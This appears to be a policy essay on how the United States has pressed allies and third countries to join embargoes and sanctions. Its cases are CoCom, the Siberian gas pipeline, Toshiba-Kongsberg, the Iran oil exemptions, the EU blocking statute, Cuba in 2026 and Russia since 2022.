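Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, describes CoCom's three lists of controlled goods, which covered arms, nuclear materials, and civilian goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Nearly all the arguments were about the civilian goods. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask the committee for an exception, and every other member had to agree. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United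 States had objected to 30 of those 31.

The committee could not punish anyone, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws, some trying harder than others. When it was unclear whether the lists covered a machine, American companies tended to refuse the order or ask for permission, while foreign companies were more likely to ship it, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). A government could override the committee's refusal to approve a sale by declaring a national interest. That happened only about a dozen times in thirty years, but governments often avoided bringing awkward cases to the committee.

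CoCom's members had little trade to lose by joining. Lind and Mastanduno note that trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of the members' total trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members also belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union. In the earlier notation, *c*, the cost of joining, was low and *a*, the member's own benefit, was high. If allies found it difficult to cooperate even then, they should find it harder over China.

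### Two explanations of allied cooperation

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno explains the allies' cooperation mainly by what they stood to gain and lose. They cooperated when the control lists were short and limited to goods of real military value, and when they shared the American view of the Soviet threat. They also needed to see that the United States was not seeking exceptions for its own companies while refusing other countries' requests, or using the controls to punish Soviet behaviour unrelated to military technology.

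By this account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, the United States became less restrained in seeking exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and the United States, which had the strictest national controls, submitted about half of the requests. One exception allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. Other members then also asked for more exceptions, and some ignored the committee.

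Lisa Martin, also a political scientist, focuses more on whether the allies believed the United States. Each ally wants the others to bear the losses, so the leading state has to threaten or pay them, and they have to believe it will follow through. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the leader becomes more believable when it chooses sanctions that hurt itself and when it works through an international institution, because backing down would then embarrass it at home and abroad. In the notation used earlier, Martin's account is about *p* and *q*, the credibility of threats and promises, while Mastanduno's is mostly about *a* and *c*.

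Martin tested the argument on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly sanctions went together with more cooperation. The costs may not have caused the cooperation, because governments accept heavy losses mainly over dangers they take seriously, and their allies may share those concerns. Martin also warns that the statistical model cannot predict with any precision how many countries will join.

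### 1951: the threat to cut off aid

When CoCom began, the United States was paying for much of Western Europe's recovery under the Marshall Plan. The following figures, in billions of dollars, come from the Office of Technology Assessment. Trade means exports plus imports.

| Year | US economic aid to Western Europe | US military aid | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
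| 1949 | 6.3 | – | 1.8 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In October 1951 Congress tied this money to the embargo through the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, Laurie Battle. The act (U.S. Congress, 1951) required the administration to end all aid to any country that knowingly let listed goods go to the Soviet bloc. The president could make exceptions for shipments of oil, transport equipment and industrial goods if ending the aid would clearly harm American security, but not for shipments of arms or nuclear materials. The United States had no aid to withdraw from countries that received none, so it only invited them to cooperate.

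The same aid therefore served as both inducement and penalty, since allies kept receiving it if they complied with the embargo and would lose it if they didn't. By Baldwin's test this was a threat, because the allies already expected the aid.

The United States never cut off aid to a country for selling listed goods to the Soviet bloc. President Truman explained why in a letter of December 1952 (Truman Library 1952). Britain, France and Italy had shipped $2.5 million of listed goods to the bloc, including ball bearings, locomotives and rolling-mill equipment, under contracts signed before the embargo. Truman had already excused the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark for shipments worth $3.3 million, including a Danish tanker for the Soviet Union. The United States had given Western Europe $25.8 billion since the war, about ten thousand times the value of the British, French and Italian shipments.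 Truman thought that cutting off aid to these three countries, the largest European members of NATO, would bring down the whole alliance.

Truman also argued that ending the aid would increase trade with the East. The allies were buying coal, grain and timber from the Soviet bloc because they lacked the dollars to buy them elsewhere, and American aid supplied some of those dollars. Without it they would have bought more from the East and had to send more goods in return, which would have made it harder for them to join the controls. A state faces this problem whenever it threatens to stop a payment it makes largely for its own benefit.

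A threat that isn't credible can still have some effect. Washington asked the allies to freeze the old contracts while it reviewed them, and the allies cancelled about a quarter of them. The State Department also reported each exception to Congress, listing the country, the goods and their value, which may have discouraged others. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether aid continued because the Act had limited the trade or because officials wanted to avoid a quarrel.

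The same study says that American economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) gives more weight to the Korean War, which made Western Europeans fear a Soviet attack, and points out that the State Department opposed coercing allies. The dates mostly support Mastanduno. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951, two months before the Battle Act's embargo took effect. An earlier law had already linked aid to exports, so leverage may explain part of that growth. But by August 1954, a year after the fighting in Korea stopped, the allies had got the list cut to about 170 items. If aid had been decisive, the list should have stayed intact for longer, because American aid that year was still $2.9 billion, well above the value of Western Europe's trade with the East.

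In return for the shorter list, which left the allies with less to give up, American officials persuaded them to enforce the remaining controls better. Mastanduno calls this a tacit exchange. Martin's account fits less well. Aid on this scale was a visible cost that made American promises easy to believe, but it also gave the United States so much to lose in Europe that nobody had to take the threat very seriously.

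### 1982: the Siberian gas pipeline

An early dispute over a pipeline showed the risk of asking allies for more than they thought necessary. In 1962 the United States got NATO to adopt an embargo on large steel pipe to delay a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany forced its companies to cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline was about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

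In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that was to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. This was an early use of the idea behind the foreign direct product rule, because the ban covered turbines made in Europe with General Electric technology.

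The European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, otherwise Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a blocking statute to forbid companies in Britain to obey the American ban. When the companies delivered, Washington cut off their access to American goods, but it soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment.

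On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the ban. He said the allies had agreed to study their energy trade with the Soviet Union and strengthen controls on strategic goods. France said the same day that it was not a party to the agreement. Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, wrote in a 1987 book that the embargo had left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

Dresser's subsidiary and the turbine makers were exposed to American pressure because they depended on American technology. The ban's weak point was that their own governments had ordered them to deliver, which turned each company's choice into a dispute between states. The United States had little room to escalate that dispute. American companies were lobbying against the ban, and members of Congress had introduced bills to end it, as Martin notes. Washington also needed the same European governments to accept new American nuclear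 missiles the following year.

None of Mastanduno's conditions held. Gas equipment had no direct military use, the Europeans saw the pipeline as ordinary trade, and the United States was using export controls to punish the Soviet Union over Poland. Martin's argument also predicts failure, although the United States did bear some costs. Caterpillar, for example, lost an order for pipe-laying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. But Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 and did not restore it. Europeans, especially the British, were angry that he protected American farmers while asking European engineers to give up work. CoCom had not approved the ban either, so Washington had no common rule to appeal to. Both accounts predict failure, so the pipeline case does little to show which is better.

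### 1987: Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the controls. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter propellers for submarines, which NATO then found harder to track. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale's effect is uncertain.

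CoCom's lists plainly covered the machines, so the exporters got them out of Japan by describing them as a simpler model. A former employee of the Japanese trading company involved informed CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted the exporters' denials, and the case became a scandal only when the American press reported it in 1987.

Toshiba had at first refused to sell. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar machines in breach of the rules. The French government defended those sales by arguing, among other things, that CoCom "did not work very well". Each breach made the next easier, because companies that obeyed the rules could expect others to make the sales they had turned down.

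In June 1987 the US Senate voted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group, whose American sales were far larger than the roughly $17 million from the sale of the propeller machines. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and in September it raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. Norway broke up Kongsberg's trading business and passed a new export control law.

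Congress enacted a milder penalty in August 1988, after American companies that relied on Toshiba's products had lobbied against a general ban. For three years, the law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and, with some exceptions, US government purchases from them or their parent companies. The Japanese reforms came almost a year before this law, so the threat must have produced them, perhaps together with embarrassment. The penalty itself could only punish the companies and warn others.

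As with the pipeline sanctions, the United States used its own market to punish foreign companies for selling to the Soviet Union. But this time the companies had broken rules that their own governments had accepted. Japan and Norway could complain that the penalties were too severe, but they could hardly order the companies to make such sales, as France had done in 1982. The United States was demanding compliance from states that already participated, which was much easier to defend.

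Mastanduno's account fits this case well. The machines had an obvious military use, Japan and Norway both had reason to fear Soviet submarines, and looser discipline in the 1970s helps to explain the French sale and then the Japanese one. Martin's emphasis on costs fits less well, because the United States gave up very little. Martin's point about institutions fits better, because the common list left no doubt that the sale was a breach. Neither Mastanduno nor Martin says much about how badly Toshiba needed American customers, which was probably the main reason Japan responded so quickly.

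Even if the allies had enforced the controls better, the Soviet Union would still have obtained a lot of Western technology through espionage. By the early 1980s about a thousand Soviet intelligence officers were working to acquire foreign technology. The US Defense Department estimated that this work had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that Soviet central planning held the country back more than the embargo did, because it gave factory managers little reason to adopt new methods. CoCom is therefore more useful for studying how to get allies to join an embargo than for judging what an embargo can achieve.

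### 1994: from a veto to an exchange of information

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, ending the danger that CoCom's members had shared. They dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994 but kept many of its controls in their national laws while they negotiated a successor. In 1996 they and other states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members and names no target country. Members maintain a common list of arms and sensitive civilian goods and tell one another about some of their exports, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom.

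Under CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, when one member refuses to sell a listed civilian item and another then approves essentially the same sale, the second has up to 60 days afterwards to report it. Under CoCom, the first member could have blocked the sale. ASML's machines also needed separate diplomacy because, although extreme ultraviolet lithography is on the Wassenaar list, the listing does not oblige the Netherlands to refuse a sale to China.

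Each member still has a veto over the list itself, because changes require consensus. Russia has used its veto to block new items, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Since 2022 other members have discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers at Wassenaar, then adopted them in national law instead of adding them to the list. SIPRI sees this as a sign that the forum is still useful. But controls adopted one country at a time give buyers time to stockpile, as they did with ASML's machines.

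CoCom members could veto each other's sales of controlled technology. Getting approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, and Europeans suspected Washington of delaying their requests to help American competitors. But the veto offered some protection to a member that gave up a sale, because the others had informally agreed not to take the order without its consent. The United States has since used the foreign direct product rule to recover much of its power to block allied sales. Its allies have no comparable way to block American sales such as that of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which the Dutch or the Japanese could have vetoed under CoCom's rules.

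## Iran: secondary sanctions on oil buyers and banks

The United States wanted other countries to stop buying Iran's oil, whereas CoCom had restricted what its own members sold. Iran was enriching uranium, which can fuel power stations or, at much higher purity, bombs, and the UN Security Council had told it to stop. American law already barred American companies from most trade with Iran, so the United States had few primary sanctions left to add. Oil provided nearly 70% of the Iranian government's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2012), and its buyers were in Asia and Europe. In this case Iran is the restricted party, and the targets are the countries that bought its oil.

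### The 180-day test

A 2010 law let the US Treasury close the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks. In December 2011 Congress extended the threat to banks dealing with Iran's central bank, which handled much of the oil money. This second law, reproduced in OFAC's *Imposition of Sanctions with Respect to the Financial Sector of Iran*, sets out four steps for oil.

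1. The president had to find that other producers had enough oil for Iran's customers to buy significantly less from Iran. President Obama did so on 30 March 2012.
2. From 28 June 2012, a foreign bank that knowingly handled a significant payment for Iranian oil could lose its American accounts. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Amends Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* confirms that this applied to central banks too.
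3. A country's banks were exempt for 180 days if the US secretary of state found that the country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian crude.
4. To renew the exemption, the country had to cut its purchases again or stop them altogether.

The penalty applied to banks, but they were exempt only if their country cut its purchases of Iranian oil. A Korean bank that wanted to keep its dollar business therefore needed its government to get Korean refiners to buy less.

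Congress never set a percentage for what counted as a significant reduction. In a later amendment, it specified only that the term included any cut in price or volume "toward a complete cessation". Officials judged each country by its overall trend, which let them ask less of some buyers than of others.

The test turned one large demand into several small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing to comply would cost a country 10 in expected penalties. Ending all purchases at once would cost it 15, because its refineries are set up for Iranian crude and new contracts take time. Cutting purchases by a fifth would cost only 2. The country would refuse to end all purchases but agree to the smaller cut. Six months later, it would face a demand for another such cut, backed by the same penalty. After four cuts, it would be buying 41% of what it used to. A government that foresees this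 may still prefer gradual cuts, because the extra time makes each one cheaper.

The small steps also helped Washington. If it had demanded an immediate end to purchases of Iranian oil and China or India had refused, it would have had to cut off major banks in a large economy or back down.

Two other features lowered the cost to buyers. The law required the president to encourage other producers to pump more, and EIA's *Under sanctions, Iran’s crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) reports that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Nigeria and Angola supplied much of the replacement oil. From February 2013, exempt countries also had to keep the money they owed Iran in domestic accounts, where Iran could use it only for trade with them. This gave their exporters a customer that could not easily buy elsewhere. The Dutch have no equivalent in the dispute over ASML, because ASML cannot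 replace a customer as large as China as easily as an oil buyer can replace a supplier.

### How much the buyers cut

In the table, the 2011 figures and the totals come from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The Asian figures for 2013 are rounded from customs data, so the comparison is approximate.

| Buyer | 2011 (barrels a day) | 2013 (barrels a day) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
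| European Union | nearly 600,000 | almost none | about −100% |
| China | 550,000 | 430,000 | −22% |
| India | 320,000 | 195,000 | −39% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 175,000 | −44% |
| South Korea | 250,000 | 135,000 | −46% |
| All buyers | 2,600,000 | just under 1,300,000 | −50% |

Every major remaining buyer of Iranian oil qualified for an exemption from the sanctions. Clinton (2012), in *Statement by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on Iranian Oil Purchases*, renewed the exemptions for nine economies, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and counted 20 economies that were still reducing their purchases. China cut its purchases by a smaller percentage than the other large buyers but still qualified, probably because the United States accepted less from the country best able to retaliate.

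The EU accounts for nearly half of the fall, about 600,000 of 1.3 million barrels a day. It adopted its own embargo on 23 January 2012 because it shared the American concern about Iran's nuclear programme, so American secondary sanctions did not cause most of that cut, though they may have hastened it. PBS (2012) reported that the French oil company Total stopped buying in December 2011, before the EU announced its boycott, and that other refiners had trouble clearing payments.

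Buyers outside the EU cut their purchases by about 700,000 barrels a day, or 35%. Secondary sanctions mattered most for these buyers, but the EU also contributed by forbidding European companies, which insured most of the world's tankers, to cover those carrying Iranian oil. Japan's government had to provide cover itself so that its refiners could keep importing. The two measures reinforced each other, and the trade figures are not enough to separate their effects completely.

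### From lost oil sales to the 2015 deal

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with six powers, including the United States. Iran stopped expanding its nuclear programme, and in return the United States let the six remaining buyers of Iranian oil keep importing at current levels. The Senate Energy Committee put the resulting exports at about 1.0 to 1.1 million barrels a day. Because the law required buyers to keep cutting their imports, the United States could offer a pause in the cuts without lifting the sanctions.

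The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. It limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% purity and its stockpile to 300 kilograms for 15 years, under close inspection. The main sanctions relief came on 16 January 2016, after the UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), certified that Iran had taken the required steps. By 2017 oil exports were close to their old level, and Iran had regained access to more than $120 billion of reserves held abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2017).

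Most analysts think the sanctions helped to produce the deal, but they disagree about how much. In January 2015, the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Iran Sanctions* that sanctions had "arguably contributed" to the interim agreement. That November, after the final deal, Katzman (2015) wrote in *Iran Sanctions* that they had "undoubtedly contributed". DW goes further, calling the use of secondary sanctions a successful effort to bring Iran to negotiate.

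The timing supports a link between the sanctions and the interim agreement, since Iran's economy shrank by about a tenth in the two years before it. But the Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that Iran had been able to develop its nuclear programme even when the sanctions were at their strongest. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by late 2013. Two political changes also made a deal easier. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 after he campaigned on ending the dispute, and the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. Iran probably wanted sanctions relief enough to bargain for it, but it might have refused an offer that required it to give up enrichment entirely.

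### 2018: European governments refuse and European companies leave

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany opposed the decision and wanted their companies to keep trading with Iran. The United States again gave eight buyers 180-day exemptions that November, but ended them in May 2019 and demanded that purchases fall to zero.

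In June 2018 the European Commission added the revived Iran sanctions to the annex of the EU's blocking statute. The statute forbids Europeans to comply with the American laws listed in the annex, voids foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for their losses. The EU adopted it in November 1996 against the Helms-Burton Act, which let Americans sue foreign companies over property that Cuba had confiscated. A political settlement in 1998, in which Washington held back the main penalties, left the statute largely untested.

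By then large companies were already leaving. Total, Siemens, Allianz and the Danish shipping company Maersk announced within ten days of the American withdrawal that they would wind down or leave their Iranian business, according to *Thirty years of doing nothing* (Martinez Poll, 2026), a critical essay on the statute. Maersk's chief executive said that a company with business in the United States could not also work in Iran.

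The EU's blocking statute did not stop European firms from complying with American sanctions because the fines were small compared with the American sales they risked losing. Germany could fine a company up to €500,000 for complying. If a German manufacturer sold €10 billion of goods a year in the United States and saw a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a year's sales, its expected loss would be €10 million, twenty times the maximum fine.

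The fine is also unlikely. EU members set their own penalties and seldom impose them. *One case in thirty years* (Martinez Poll, 2026) found a single German fine procedure since 1996, which the authorities dropped. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG, which had closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers before its sale to an American fund. The dispute ended when the US Treasury gave BAWAG a licence to reopen the accounts.

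The EU's highest court made the statute somewhat stronger in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled its contracts with a blacklisted Iranian bank, and the court held that a company can violate the statute by obeying US sanctions even if no American official has ordered it to. If the evidence suggests that a company was obeying the sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason for cancelling. But the court added that judges must weigh the losses a company would suffer by keeping such a contract, which gives companies with the most American business the best argument for an exception. The Telekom group made about half of its sales in the United States.

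In 2018 no European government ordered Total to stay in Iran or offered to cover its American losses. During the 1982 pipeline dispute, France had ordered a specific company to deliver, and the company did.

Britain, France and Germany tried to solve the payment problem. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, which was meant to match European exports to Iran with imports from it, so that no money crossed the border and nobody needed dollars. It completed its first transaction in March 2020, handled only a few more, and closed in 2023 (CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*). Its owners blamed Iranian obstruction. But a basic weakness of INSTEX was that it removed dollars only from the Iranian sale and not from the rest of the exporter's business, so a company with American customers could still lose those customers.

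Secondary sanctions thus got companies to comply although their governments refused to participate. Iran's petroleum exports fell by about three-quarters, from a peak of 2.8 million barrels a day to 680,000 by mid-2020, according to *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* (Pyziur, 2024). They fell by half in 2011–13, when Europe was helping. The pandemic cut oil demand everywhere in 2020, so sanctions probably caused somewhat less of the later drop than the figures suggest.

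### The oil goes to small Chinese refiners

Iran's oil exports later recovered, which Pyziur attributes to lax enforcement and "skillful evasion". Almost all of the growth came from sales to China. Companies that track tankers estimate that China was buying more than a million barrels a day by 2023, about twice as much as in 2011.

China's large state oil companies, which have foreign partners and need dollars, largely stopped buying openly after the exemptions ended. Small independent refiners, mostly in Shandong province, took over. They sell fuel inside China, pay in yuan and have few or no American assets, so the threat of losing access to dollars hardly matters to them. Tanker crews turn off their tracking signals and transfer the oil to other ships near Malaysia, and traders then sell it as another country's oil. Iran has to offer these refiners a discount, which reduces its revenue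 and compensates them for the risk.

In March 2025 the United States began blacklisting the refiners themselves. Blacklisting can hurt a small refiner if its bank or port operator stops serving it to protect American business. But another refiner can take its place, and the United States hesitated to punish the large Chinese banks whose withdrawal would have hurt most.

The trade shrank sharply only after war began in 2026. The United States reimposed a naval blockade of Iran on 13 July, and Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, reported fewer cargoes on offer and higher prices. Gnana (2026), in *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, reported that by late August China's imports of Iranian oil had nearly halved since the war began. Strike damage to Iran's oil facilities and buyers' fear of more sanctions also contributed to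 the decline.

### Iran's nuclear programme since 2018

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. In 2021 it began enriching to 60%, which is technically close to the 90% used in weapons. The renewed sanctions had not produced the stricter agreement President Trump wanted. Iran presented its breaches as a response to the withdrawal, but nobody can know whether it would otherwise have kept to the deal until the limits expired.

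Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted, and they came back into force in late September. A second American-Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It also hit nuclear facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News.

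Inspectors now know much less about the programme than they did under the deal. Iran has not let them return to the sites bombed in 2025, and says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, but the agency has been unable to verify that stock since June 2025. It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared the day before the bombing (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). A memorandum signed in June was meant to end the war, but talks had stalled by 7 December (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)).

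Sanctions alone do not explain this outcome. They were in force both during the interim agreement and when Iran later expanded its nuclear programme, and since 2025 the bombing has changed the programme more than any economic measure.

### Cuba in 2026: the blocking statute's original purpose

On 1 May 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing secondary sanctions on foreign companies and banks that deal with much of Cuba's economy. The United States soon blacklisted GAESA, the military conglomerate that owns most of the country's hotels, and gave foreign companies until 5 June to cut ties with it.

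The shipping companies CMA CGM of France and Hapag-Lloyd of Germany stopped taking Cuban bookings in mid-May, which could affect up to 60% of the island's shipping by volume. Both publicly cited the US executive order as the reason, so they evidently had little fear of the blocking statute (Trompiz, Steitz and Sherwood (2026), *Shippers Hapag-Lloyd, CMA CGM Suspend Cuba Bookings After US Executive Order*). The Spanish hotel groups Iberostar and Meliá stopped running a combined 27 hotels in Cuba without officially blaming Washington. In July, after the US blacklisted Cuba's tourism ministry, they gave up their remaining hotels there (Belly of the Beast, *U.S. Economic War Drives Hotel Chains Out of Cuba*).

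Some of the companies lost little by leaving Cuba. *Meliá and Iberostar quit Cuba* (Caraballo, 2026) reports that the country received 56% fewer tourists in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, and that most of Meliá's 15 affected hotels had been closed for months because of the energy crisis. The case is therefore weaker evidence of the strength of American pressure than the exits from Iran, where companies gave up a growing market.

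It does show how little the EU was prepared to do. The statute's annex lists older American laws on Cuba but not the new order, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The 1 May 2026 Executive Order on Cuba* says it is an open question whether the order will be added. The Commission encouraged a "constructive dialogue" between Washington and Havana, while Spain, France and Germany said they were following events (Politico's *European companies flee Cuba as US sanctions go into effect*). In November Washington extended the order to four more sectors, including technology and manufacturing.

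The EU also has to decide whether to use the statute to protect the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which the United States blacklisted on 9 October. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to act before a temporary American licence expires. The EU cares far more about the court than about Cuban hotels, so failing to act for the court would be stronger evidence that it will not use the statute against Washington.

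CSIS warns that each such campaign gives allied companies another reason to use the dollar less, which would eventually weaken the threat of sanctions. That would take years. Even if the EU added the Cuba order to the annex now, Meliá would still risk losing two American hotels, and its banks would still need dollars.

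## Russia since 2022: pressure on trading partners that did not join the sanctions

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 45 countries and territories imposed sanctions on Russia. They included the United States, the EU's members, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland. *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025) estimates that this coalition has about 60% of the world's economic output but only 15% of its people. The ten largest emerging economies, which include China, India, Brazil, the UAE and NATO member Turkey, did not join. No UN resolution obliged them to, because Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

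Most of the countries that joined the sanctions were American allies that already feared Russia, so *a*, their own benefit from joining, was high, as it had been for CoCom's members. For other countries, the sanctions raised *c* by making it more profitable to stay out, because Western companies that left Russia left customers behind. Astrov (2026), in *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?*, finds that countries outside the coalition benefited from these departures and became major intermediaries in Russia's trade. Washington put most of its pressure on these countries' banks and traders, which had more to lose than their governments did.

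### How Western goods kept reaching Russia

Exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved, while their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply. These three countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* describes the increase as far too large for local demand to explain, though it calls this evidence circumstantial.

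Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, tested the suspicion with monthly trade records for several thousand product types from January 2017 to December 2023. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, these three countries against the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against other goods. Suppose, for illustration, that European exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan doubled while exports of other goods there rose by half, and that elsewhere both kinds grew equally. They would attribute the rise in other goods to Kazakhstan's general trade boom, and only the extra growth in sanctioned goods, about 33% (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33), to the sanctions.

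The real figure was 25% to 45%, depending on the type of goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months. The estimate probably understates the rerouting, because many Western companies also stopped selling Russia goods that were still legal, and Russian buyers had reason to get those through neighbouring countries too.

The study also compared European records of exports to the three countries with those countries' records of imports from Europe. Before 2022 the two figures nearly matched. Since then, more than $2 billion of goods a year have left Europe declared for Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan and never arrived. They most likely entered Russia by road or rail and stayed there. Such goods made up about half of the abnormal exports. In February 2023 the EU banned its exporters from sending dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) through Russia to other countries,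 a measure that needed no cooperation from Kazakhstan. The gap for those goods then shrank somewhat compared with the gap for other goods.

All of this rerouting replaced only about 10% of the sanctioned goods that the EU and Britain had stopped selling directly to Russia, though the share was much higher for hundreds of individual products. But many Western products never pass through Europe. A company in California may design a phone that a Chinese factory assembles and a trader in Dubai sells to Moscow. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) could track such sales because Russian customs records list each product's brand. They used about 12 million of these records for 2022 alone.

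One study found that direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. By 2023, intermediaries in countries such as the UAE and Turkey had replaced about a fifth of the lost industrial and dual-use goods. Non-Western brands replaced another 20% to 40%. Russia therefore went without roughly half of the lost goods, and it paid more for what it got. Prices of Western-brand goods rose about 25% more than those of comparable goods from other brands.

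The coalition cared most about some 50 product types that Russia needs for weapons, such as chips, navigation equipment and computer-controlled machine tools. It calls these "high-priority" goods. Russia imported $12.5 billion worth of them in 2023, according to Ribakova (2025), in *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, and China played some part in 90% of the trade. Turkey became one of the main sellers of chips to Russia although it does not produce them.

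Only 42% of these imports evaded or broke the coalition's controls. Ribakova also reports that Chinese companies made about half of the imports in China. This was backfilling by a country that had never agreed to the controls, so the coalition could not stop it by catching smugglers. It had to make the sales riskier for someone who had something to lose.

### Executive Order 14114 and the Chinese banks

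President Biden signed Executive Order 14114 on 22 December 2023. According to LegisTrack's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), the order lets the US Treasury sanction foreign banks that carry out significant transactions with Russia's military-industrial base. The Treasury can restrict a bank's American correspondent accounts or freeze its American assets.

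The 2020 Iran order applied only to banks that acted knowingly, but this order has no such condition. A bank that handled a payment for ball bearings could be sanctioned even if it thought they were for tractors. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia order. That brought in Russia's largest banks, which handle payments for all kinds of ordinary trade.

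China accounts for 34% of Russia's trade, but Russia accounts for only 4% of China's. A large Chinese bank therefore had little reason to risk its dollar business for Russian customers. Many banks began checking payments more closely, took longer to clear them and sent some back, particularly payments for industrial equipment, electronics and chips. Russia and China settle about 90% of their trade in yuan or roubles, but this had the same weakness as INSTEX, since a large bank still needed dollars for its other business.

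In June 2024 the Bank of China's Russian subsidiary stopped dealing with Russian banks that were under American sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024), which cites the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The subsidiary was the second-largest Chinese bank in Russia and specialised in yuan payments between the two countries.

The threat had these effects even though Washington had hardly carried it out. In July 2024, a Hong Kong democracy group was still urging Washington to start sanctioning Chinese banks under the order, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Secondary Sanctions, Higher Fines Needed to Curb Hong Kong-Russia Trade, Group Says* (2024).

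### How Russian importers adapted

Russian importers soon found other ways to pay. By April 2024, intermediaries were handling up to half of Russia's payments to China, according to Reuters sources cited in *Half of Russia's payments to China made through middlemen, sources say* (AML Intelligence, 2024). Other importers paid through Central Asia, bartered goods, or used the Chinese branch of VTB, a sanctioned Russian bank. Some turned to small Chinese banks that did little business in dollars and specialised in Russian business, much as the Bank of Kunlun had once served Iran.

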